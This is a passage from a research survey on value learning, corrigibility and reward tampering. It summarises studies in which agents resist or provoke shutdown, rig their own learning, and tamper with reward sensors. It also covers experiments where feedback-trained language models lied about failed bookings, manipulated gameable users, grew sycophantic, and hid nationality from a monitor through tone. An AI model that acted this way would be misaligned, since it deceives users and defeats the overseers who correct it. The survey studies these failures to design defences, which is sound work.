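plus any constants left over from earlier changes. E stands for the expected value. The subtracted term removes everything the agent expects to gain under *v*, and the added term pays it what it would have expected to gain if it had kept *u*. Both are constants, so after the switch they have no effect on which action is best.

Suppose the household robot expects a total utility of 10 from serving tea under *u* and 4 from serving coffee under *v*. After the switch, its utility is *v* − 4 + 10, which has an expected value of 10, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal or causing it. If it could raise its expected total under *v* from 4 to 9, the formula would become *v* − 9 + 10, and the expected value would still be 10. By Armstrong's theorem, such an agent acts purely on *u* before the change and purely on *v* afterwards, provided the utility it can obtain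 is bounded. This holds only for changes that arrive through the prescribed signal, so the agent would still resist anyone who tried to alter its values in another way.

The agent plans as if the change will never happen. Armstrong's lemma gives an odd example. Suppose the agent can gain 3 units of *u* now or 5 units later, and the switch to *v* will come in between. It waits for the 5, because it would collect them if the signal for the switch failed. After the switch it no longer cares about *u*, so it gets neither the 3 units nor the 5.

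### What indifference leaves out

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined the indifference technique in a simple model of a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. One utility function covers normal operation, and another rewards shutting down safely if someone presses the button. If safe shutdown has too low a value, the agent has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button. If the value is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that its programmers have to press it. Indifference removes both incentives by adding a correction that makes the agent's expected value the same whether or not the button is pressed.

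The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Leaving out the code that stops the machines on command saves a little time, so normal operation is worth 100 without the code and 99.99 with it. If someone presses the button, the shutdown function gives −1,000 to machinery that keeps running and 0 to machinery that stops. The correction cancels this difference by making the shutdown case worth as much as normal operation. Without the code, the shutdown case is worth −1,000 + 1,000 + 100 = 100, and with the code it is worth 99.99, so the agent leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do so for even the smallest gain in normal operation, no matter how large the loss after the button is pressed.

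For a value learner, the equivalent of this code is the machinery that receives the signal and updates the agent's values. The two 2015 papers differ on how far the result applies to Armstrong's version. Soares and colleagues, who include Armstrong, write that his version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so accept bad gambles. In his own paper, Armstrong concedes that his agent might not preserve its updating machinery and might create other agents without any. He also accepts that it will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, because indifference requires this.

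In another failure, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction makes shutdown worth as much as the agent expects to get if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values both cases at 10 and builds the arm. It acts as if shutting itself down after tails would prevent the coin from landing tails. Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of hypothetical events might solve this problem, but they considered the failure to preserve shutdown behavior harder to fix.

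They did not expect uncertainty about utility functions to make an agent corrigible either. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off before it could drug them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. In Dewey's terms, the programmers' mistake is in the rule that links evidence to utility functions, and no evidence can lead the agent to revise that rule.

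### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, returned to agents that learn and act at the same time. Their reward function assigns a number to a complete history, as a utility function does. A learning process assigns each reward function *R* a probability after every complete history. They distinguish two properties that such a process may have.

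A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on which environment *μ* the agent is in. The agent then learns about *R* only by learning about *μ*:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions, weighted by their expected final probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This is close to Armstrong's simple conservation condition. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

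Their main example is a child who asks a parent what career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Banking is easy to do well at and brings a reward of 10, while being a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

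If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since asking either parent gives each career a probability of one half. But it is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no single reward function can be correct, because the result depends on whom the child asks.

In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps them anyway because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The average stays the same while the agent changes which reward function goes with which fact, a flaw that Armstrong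 found in 2015 with "the moral value is the hard one".

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same behavior, so replacing one with the other does not stop the chess agent from losing on purpose. The equivalence can also require strange reward functions. In the independent-parents case, the correct function in a world where both parents say "banker" becomes one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

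Worse still, a riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss under every reward function. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because being a banker is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored one unit higher under either function. The researchers prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a loss if its process is unriggable, but that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions produces one.

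Their remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the correct reward function by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They illustrate it with an agent instructed to maximize a reward written in an envelope. The agent can't influence the reward if someone wrote it an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it itself. The instruction can instead refer to the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent then learns nothing about that reward by writing its own message.

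They tested the remedy in a small grid with the father one square to the agent's left and the mother two squares to its right. Money lay one square up and a stethoscope one square down, and each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own count | True value | Value for the counterfactual agent |
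|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either with equal probability | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

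In the first case, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking a question, as in the sophisticated version of Cake or Death. The results confirm that the ordinary agent fails as the theory predicts, but they cannot show that the remedy finds the right goal, because the same default policy defines the true value.

The remedy also takes away much of the designers' freedom to correct mistakes, a freedom that made learning attractive. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

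### When the person's preferences change too

Both definitions of correctness in the tea example assume that the owner has a stable wish, or at least gives a definite answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, each action may change a person's state of mind as well as the world, and how the person evaluates events depends on their state of mind.

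Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. His present self rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. They also prove a more general result for settings in which a person can change only once and never change back. If influence leads to a higher long-run average rating than the system could get without it, influence is optimal for a long enough planning horizon.

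Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead may show clickbait to get an immediate click, while one that plans further ahead would account for the user's later loss of trust. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the direct incentive to change them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers.

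A similar remedy to the counterfactual one is to judge outcomes by the preferences the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. This approach does not aim to help people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway, and it can still lead to harmful influence. For example, an assistant might encourage a man to fulfill his ambition of becoming a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it.

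Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. They conclude that designers cannot avoid deciding for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate.

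They also apply the model to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. They liken RLHF to an objective that counts only the person's final judgment, after any persuasion has taken effect. Under this objective, converting Bob yields a gain in a single step.

### Experiments on models trained on feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a user's approval is the training signal. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model, in conversations with simulated users, played by a second language model that rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth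 as if users had given them a thumbs down. They trained the model on these and repeated the process with new conversations.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. It learned to leave out the drawbacks when users asked for advice about a risky activity. In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

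The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behavior, while treating everyone else properly. It could also learn to rely on an arbitrary clue, such as a favorite color. In one variant, half the users were gameable but both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Like Armstrong's child, the model had learned that the result depends on whom it is dealing with.

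Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, this stopped the model from lying but not from steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Soares and colleagues had similarly warned in 2015 that a penalty for deception would only lead an agent to look for methods that the penalty did not cover.

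These experiments do not show that the models planned as Armstrong's agents do, because training could have produced the behavior by reinforcing whatever replies won approval. When the researchers let one model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues call the behavior feedback gaming rather than tampering, because the model exploited flaws in people's ratings without making lasting changes to their values. Training over up to ten conversational turns was too unstable to test whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. Some of the situations were also unrealistic, such as one in which a booking tool always failed.

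Evidence from real users shows milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. The versions differed in how much weight their training gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a "Love". Greater weight led to more "Love" reactions, but the most heavily optimized version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, apparently because doing so attracted these reactions. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to changes in the model's personality, so it is unclear whether users were better served.

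Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is the best-documented way in which models exploit feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how training can increase it. Developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. To a first approximation, optimizing the chatbot against this reward model makes agreement more common if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than other answers. If a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, and training doubles the weight of agreeing answers relative to the rest, it will then agree 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. Like Armstrong's condition, the penalty keeps a quantity from drifting during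 learning, but it doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy models show before feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites early work that found sycophancy in models with no feedback training, and a later attempt that failed to reproduce this on OpenAI's models. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and reasoning training reduced it. In another cited study, 11 models took whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken in 48% of cases. Feedback therefore seems to amplify sycophancy in many models, but may not be its only source.

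An agent could steer its own learning only if it could change people's minds and predict the result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers instructed models to manipulate people on questions of public policy, finance and health. Depending on the topic, the odds that participants reversed their view were between 1.4 and 3.4 times those in a comparison group that used no AI. Because the models were following instructions, the result measures their ability to manipulate people, not whether feedback training leads them to do so.

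In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models forecast how far manipulative conversations would shift people's beliefs, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts. This is well short of the certainty that Armstrong gave his agent, but an agent that maximizes expected utility can act on a rough forecast. The study also found that prompts from existing automated systems for detecting manipulation did not track how much people's beliefs changed.

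## Treating reward as evidence about the utility function

An agent that learns its values from feedback can also corrupt what it learns without influencing anyone, by tampering with the feedback channel. Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning in 2016 to address this problem. They wanted to keep the convenience of reinforcement learning, but their agent would use the rewards to infer a utility function and then maximize that function instead of the rewards.

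### Two sets of beliefs

In their model, the agent takes a single action *a*, which leads to a state of the world *s*. A principal, such as the referee of a chess game, has a utility function u* that the agent doesn't know. The principal observes the state and emits an inner reward, u*(s). The agent sees only

r = d(u*(s))

where *d* describes what the agent's sensors do to the inner reward in that state. Intact sensors pass it on unchanged. If the agent has fixed its reward sensor at 1, *d* turns every inner reward into 1. This is a delusion box that acts only on the reward.

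The agent has two sets of beliefs, B for its predictions and C for its beliefs about utility functions. B(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward *r* in *s*, including the effects of any tampering. C(u) is the prior probability that the candidate utility function *u* is the true one, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give *s* the value *r*. When the agent observes a reward, it rules out every candidate that gives the state a different value, and the remaining candidates keep their relative weights.

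The value of an action follows Dewey's formula for value learners, with reward as the evidence:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × [ Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s) ]

The outer sum covers all states and rewards, and the inner sum covers all candidate utility functions.

### Inference alone changes nothing

An agent that maximizes V behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. After the agent observes *r* in state *s*, the only candidates left are those with u(s) = r. The inner sum is therefore an average of numbers that all equal *r*, so it equals *r* too, and the formula becomes

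V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

which is the expected reward. The agent takes every reward as a correct measurement of the state's utility, even a reward that it set itself.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It can also alter its reward sensor in any way. There are two candidate utility functions.

| Candidate | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
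|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's best strategy is to lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only the second candidate gives a lost game the value 1, so the reading raises that candidate's probability from 1/3 to 1. The agent then values losing at 1, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates. Fixing the sensor without losing would not help, since neither candidate is consistent with a reward of 1 in a neutral position. A plain reward maximizer would have no reason to lose, but this agent needs a state in which the false reading supports a utility function that gives that state a high value.

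### Consistency-preserving actions

The agent's two sets of beliefs disagree about the tampered state. B predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, because the agent knows what it has done to the sensor. According to C, a lost game deserves a reward of 1 with a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to detect tampering. An action is consistency-preserving if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

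for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to. Their agent may choose only among such actions, and it picks the one with the highest V.

The proof that this removes the incentive takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The expected posterior probability of a candidate *u* in state *s* is therefore

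Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

summed over all rewards. For a consistency-preserving action, B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel. What remains is C(u) times the sum of C(r | s, u), and that sum is 1 because *u* gives each state exactly one value. The expected posterior equals the prior, which is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The value of the action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

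The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain by changing that reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives.

In the chess example, the rule excludes losing with the sensor fixed at 1. The agent may still lose with an intact sensor, but doing so is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer loses on purpose.

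A simpler way to get the same formula is to have the agent maximize utility under its current beliefs C(u) from the start. Everitt and Hutter rejected this approach because, over many steps, an agent with a fixed C would never learn, while one whose C changed would have a reason to prevent the learning, like the naive agent in Cake or Death. Their agent avoids this by planning with the beliefs it will have after the reward arrives.

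### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a world of 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could work correctly, reverse the sign of every reward, always report −3 or always report 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. Each agent could go directly to any state.

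The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The other agent first inferred C from B with high precision, using two states that the researchers guaranteed to be uncorrupted. It then chose among the consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings led only to states with an intact sensor. The experiment confirms that the algebra works when B is accurate and the list of candidates is complete, but no real designer could count on those conditions.

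### What the proof assumes

B and C must agree wherever the sensors are intact, or the rule would forbid honest actions too. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from B, which any agent that plans with a model of the world already has, and finding a few states known to be uncorrupted. Each of these states yields equations for C. In the chess example, if B predicts a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 after an honest loss, the second candidate must have a prior of 1/3. The neutral position doesn't help because both candidates give it the same value. In general, the number of trusted states must be at least the number of candidates divided by the number of reward levels, so a large set of candidates requires many trusted states.

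Starting from C is harder because the designers would have to specify how every state distorts the inner reward. If they could do that, they could have the agent maximize the inner reward directly. It is also unclear how much error the proof allows. The definition requires exact equality, which learned predictions would rarely achieve.

The rule compares only the probabilities of rewards, so it permits some forms of tampering. If the two candidate utility functions in the chess example were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the reward probabilities for a lost game unchanged. The agent would then learn the opposite of the correct utility function, yet it would be indifferent to making the swap. Everitt and Hutter reply that tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else, and they expect the agent to prefer more informative signals.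 But a swapped signal is just as informative as the original to anyone who knows about the swap, and it misleads an agent that treats it as unswapped. Their theorem also doesn't rule out accidents or tampering by other people.

The theorem covers only one action and one reward. An agent that acts repeatedly could prepare for tampering many steps ahead, and its beliefs would have to stay consistent as it learned. Everitt and Hutter left the extension to repeated actions open.

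Even a consistent agent can go wrong if one of its candidate utility functions values the corrupted signal itself. "Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning" divides each state into the condition of the reward sensor and everything else, called the inner state. A utility function is inner-state-based if it ignores the condition of the sensor. If every candidate is inner-state-based, so is their weighted average, and the agent cares only about the inner state. Hibbard's model-based utility functions avoid tampering for a similar reason.

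A general set of candidates might also include

u_RL(s) = d(u′(s))

where u′ is some function that generates the inner reward. This candidate equals the observed reward whatever the sensor does. If u′ is the true utility function, no observation can ever rule it out, whereas a false reading can eliminate its honest rivals. An agent certain of u_RL would even find that tampering passed the consistency test, since B and C would both predict the false reward.

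Everitt and Hutter hoped that such candidates would have too little prior probability to matter. They also sketched a class of utility functions that can depend only slightly on the sensor. Each function scores many short stretches of the agent's representation of the world by the same rule, then adds up the scores. A corrupted sensor occupies only a few stretches, so it has little effect on the total. This approach assumes that the representation is laid out roughly like the world itself, and that people care more or less equally about every part of the world.

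### When rewards may be wrong anywhere

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treated tampering as one of several ways an observed reward can differ from the true one, along with software bugs, faulty sensors and badly chosen scoring rules. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The paper measured performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows all the facts.

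If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. Each world then has a mirror world in which a true reward of *x* becomes 1 − *x*, but a different corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so an agent that earns 80 in one earns 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

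Their next result is directly relevant to value reinforcement learning. Suppose that at most two states out of 100 are corrupt, that the agent can move to any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even then, both a reward maximizer and an agent that treats rewards only as evidence can lose up to 0.99 of the 1 unit of reward available per step. After exploring, the second agent settles in the state whose observed reward best indicates high true reward. But that state may be corrupt, and the agent has seen nothing that would reveal this. The consistency rule of 2016 removes a motive for tampering, but the agent still can't tell which states are corrupt.

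Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. A robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower gets all its evidence about showering from the broken sensor. With decoupled feedback, it could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If it observes each state's reward only from that state, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it observes the same two values from both states, the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

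In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt, in which case it can take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues judge that stories about good and bad behavior, or careful evaluations in a laboratory, could plausibly meet this condition. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because a person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that inverse reinforcement learning can produce a corrupt reward function if the person makes mistakes.

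Agents without such feedback can limit the damage by choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. This method, called quantilization, works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the other assumptions above hold, the average regret per step is at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested the random method on a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and earned an average true reward of about 0.01. The random method earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four good squares, depending on the threshold, and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one. The results varied widely from run to run because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt square stayed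 there.

### Designs that leave the reward function alone

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sorted the sources of misalignment by type and proposed a remedy for each. In their paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues used diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to make the assumptions behind several such remedies explicit. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximizing. A designer can therefore remove a motive for tampering by breaking every such chain.

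Their main example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent walks past them, but the agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. The table shows what an optimal agent of each design would do.

| Design | Reward function it pursues | Behavior |
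|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever function is in place at each step | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Current function, foreseeing changes | The present one, knowing that later functions will guide its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | The present one, as if it would guide all later actions | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
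| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from the user's data | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that would be in place if the agent had followed a safe default policy | Gathers diamonds |

The agent that foresees changes protects its goal, like the realistic agent of 2016. Ignoring changes looked like a defect in 2016 because an agent could damage itself by accident, but in this example it is an advantage because it lets the user correct a mistake.

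Direct learning is the design most similar to value reinforcement learning. The agent can't alter the intended reward function, so under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions its only incentive is to make the user's data more informative. This could still lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designers also have to specify how likely each piece of data is under each possible reward function, including data that the agent has tampered with. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the probabilities are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining two of the designs, so that the agent learns the reward function directly but ignores possible changes to the learning process. The user could then replace that process if it went wrong.

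These designs protect the reward function but not the information it receives. For that problem, the paper recommends Hibbard's approach of computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, but warns that the way the agent's model represents those beliefs may change. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed.

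### Approval of actions the agent did not take

The diagrams describe ideal agents. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead analyzes the learning algorithm and changes one step of it. A supervisor scores the agent's actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the algorithm only has to favor actions with high immediate scores. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the algorithm learns only from the supervisor's answer.

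Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or to tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the algorithm reinforces tampering. If it instead gets feedback on a separately drawn action, it still tampers half the time, regardless of which action is scored. This adds an average of 5 to both scores, so working averages 6, tampering averages 5, and the algorithm reinforces working. The proof generalizes this calculation to any corruption that adds the same amount to every score in a given state.

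The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
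| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent with nothing to gain still disturbs the blocks in about 6% of episodes. Approval and short-sighted training produced most of the improvement, and decoupling accounted for the rest. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

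Uesato and colleagues took their approval scores from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumes a supervisor who judges actions accurately. They also concede that real corruption often won't affect all answers equally. For example, an action might raise only the scores for questions about that same action, and decoupling is not guaranteed to prevent this.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

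*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies short-sighted training to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, including steps that set up a way to cheat. MONA trains each step only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

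In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.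 In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid it. They attribute this to a tendency to avoid mentioning nationality that the model had before training, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

The third experiment used a grid in which a camera ended the task once it detected a block falling into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view so that it could score with both blocks, but an agent trained with MONA did not.

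The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. And an overseer will not approve a good plan that they don't understand. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which initially looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues considered it unnecessary to give up such plans with the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

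## Learning the utility function from a person

### A machine that models its operator

People reveal what they want through their choices, requests and corrections, as well as the rewards they give. In 2015 Soares sketched a machine that would draw on all of this evidence. It builds a detailed model of the world, and its designers mark one part of the model as the operator, the person it works for. They also write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and the machine uses those preferences to rate possible outcomes. Soares called this a "do what I mean" architecture. Its main advantage is that designers don't have to list everything people care about, because a good enough model of a person already contains that information.

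The machine must apply those preferences to states of the world rather than to what the operator observes. In Soares's example, the operator has a friend who has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. If the machine rates outcomes by what the operator sees and hears, it will rate abandoning the friend higher, since the report is the same and the operator's life is better. Most people who knew the facts would choose the rescue. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had the same flaw, except that the observations that could be false were the agent's own.

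Soares also warned that such a machine may have an incentive to make its operator easier to please, a special case of manipulating the learning process. Designers can't just forbid it to influence the operator, because even a clarifying question has some influence. He offered no solution, though he did suggest that a machine might learn from labeled examples how to extract preferences, so that programmers wouldn't have to write the rules themselves. But the machine would have to accept correction and act cautiously while it was learning the rules.

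### Inferring preferences from imperfect behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's utility function from their behavior by assuming that they act optimally. In 2015 Eren Sezener combined this idea with the framework behind AIXI to describe a general way of estimating a person's values from behavior. His proposal was theoretical and did not provide a practical algorithm.

Real people don't act optimally. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this in 2016 by modeling people who have false beliefs or whose preferences shift as a temptation gets closer. In one of their examples, someone walking to a vegetarian café gives in at a doughnut shop on the way.

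Suppose that the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the meal 10, and that she divides each value by one plus the number of minutes she has to wait. When she sets out, the doughnut is 3 minutes away and the café 5. The doughnut is then worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still 2 minutes away, is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in. A program that assumes optimal behavior concludes that she prefers doughnuts, but one that allows for this kind of discounting can conclude that she prefers the meal, especially if she passed up a nearer doughnut shop when she set out.

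Evans and his colleagues also asked people to infer preferences from the same choices, and these participants too explained some choices as systematic departures from optimal behavior. But a program can correct only for the biases in its model, and one set of choices often fits several combinations of preferences and biases.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preference is the wrong target. In economics, a preference is a rule that takes the state of a person and the world and returns a choice. Sotala objects that this leaves out why people choose as they do. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In a psychological test called "Less Is More", children receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the two on the other one, although they understand the rule.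 Someone who inferred their preferences from this choice would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

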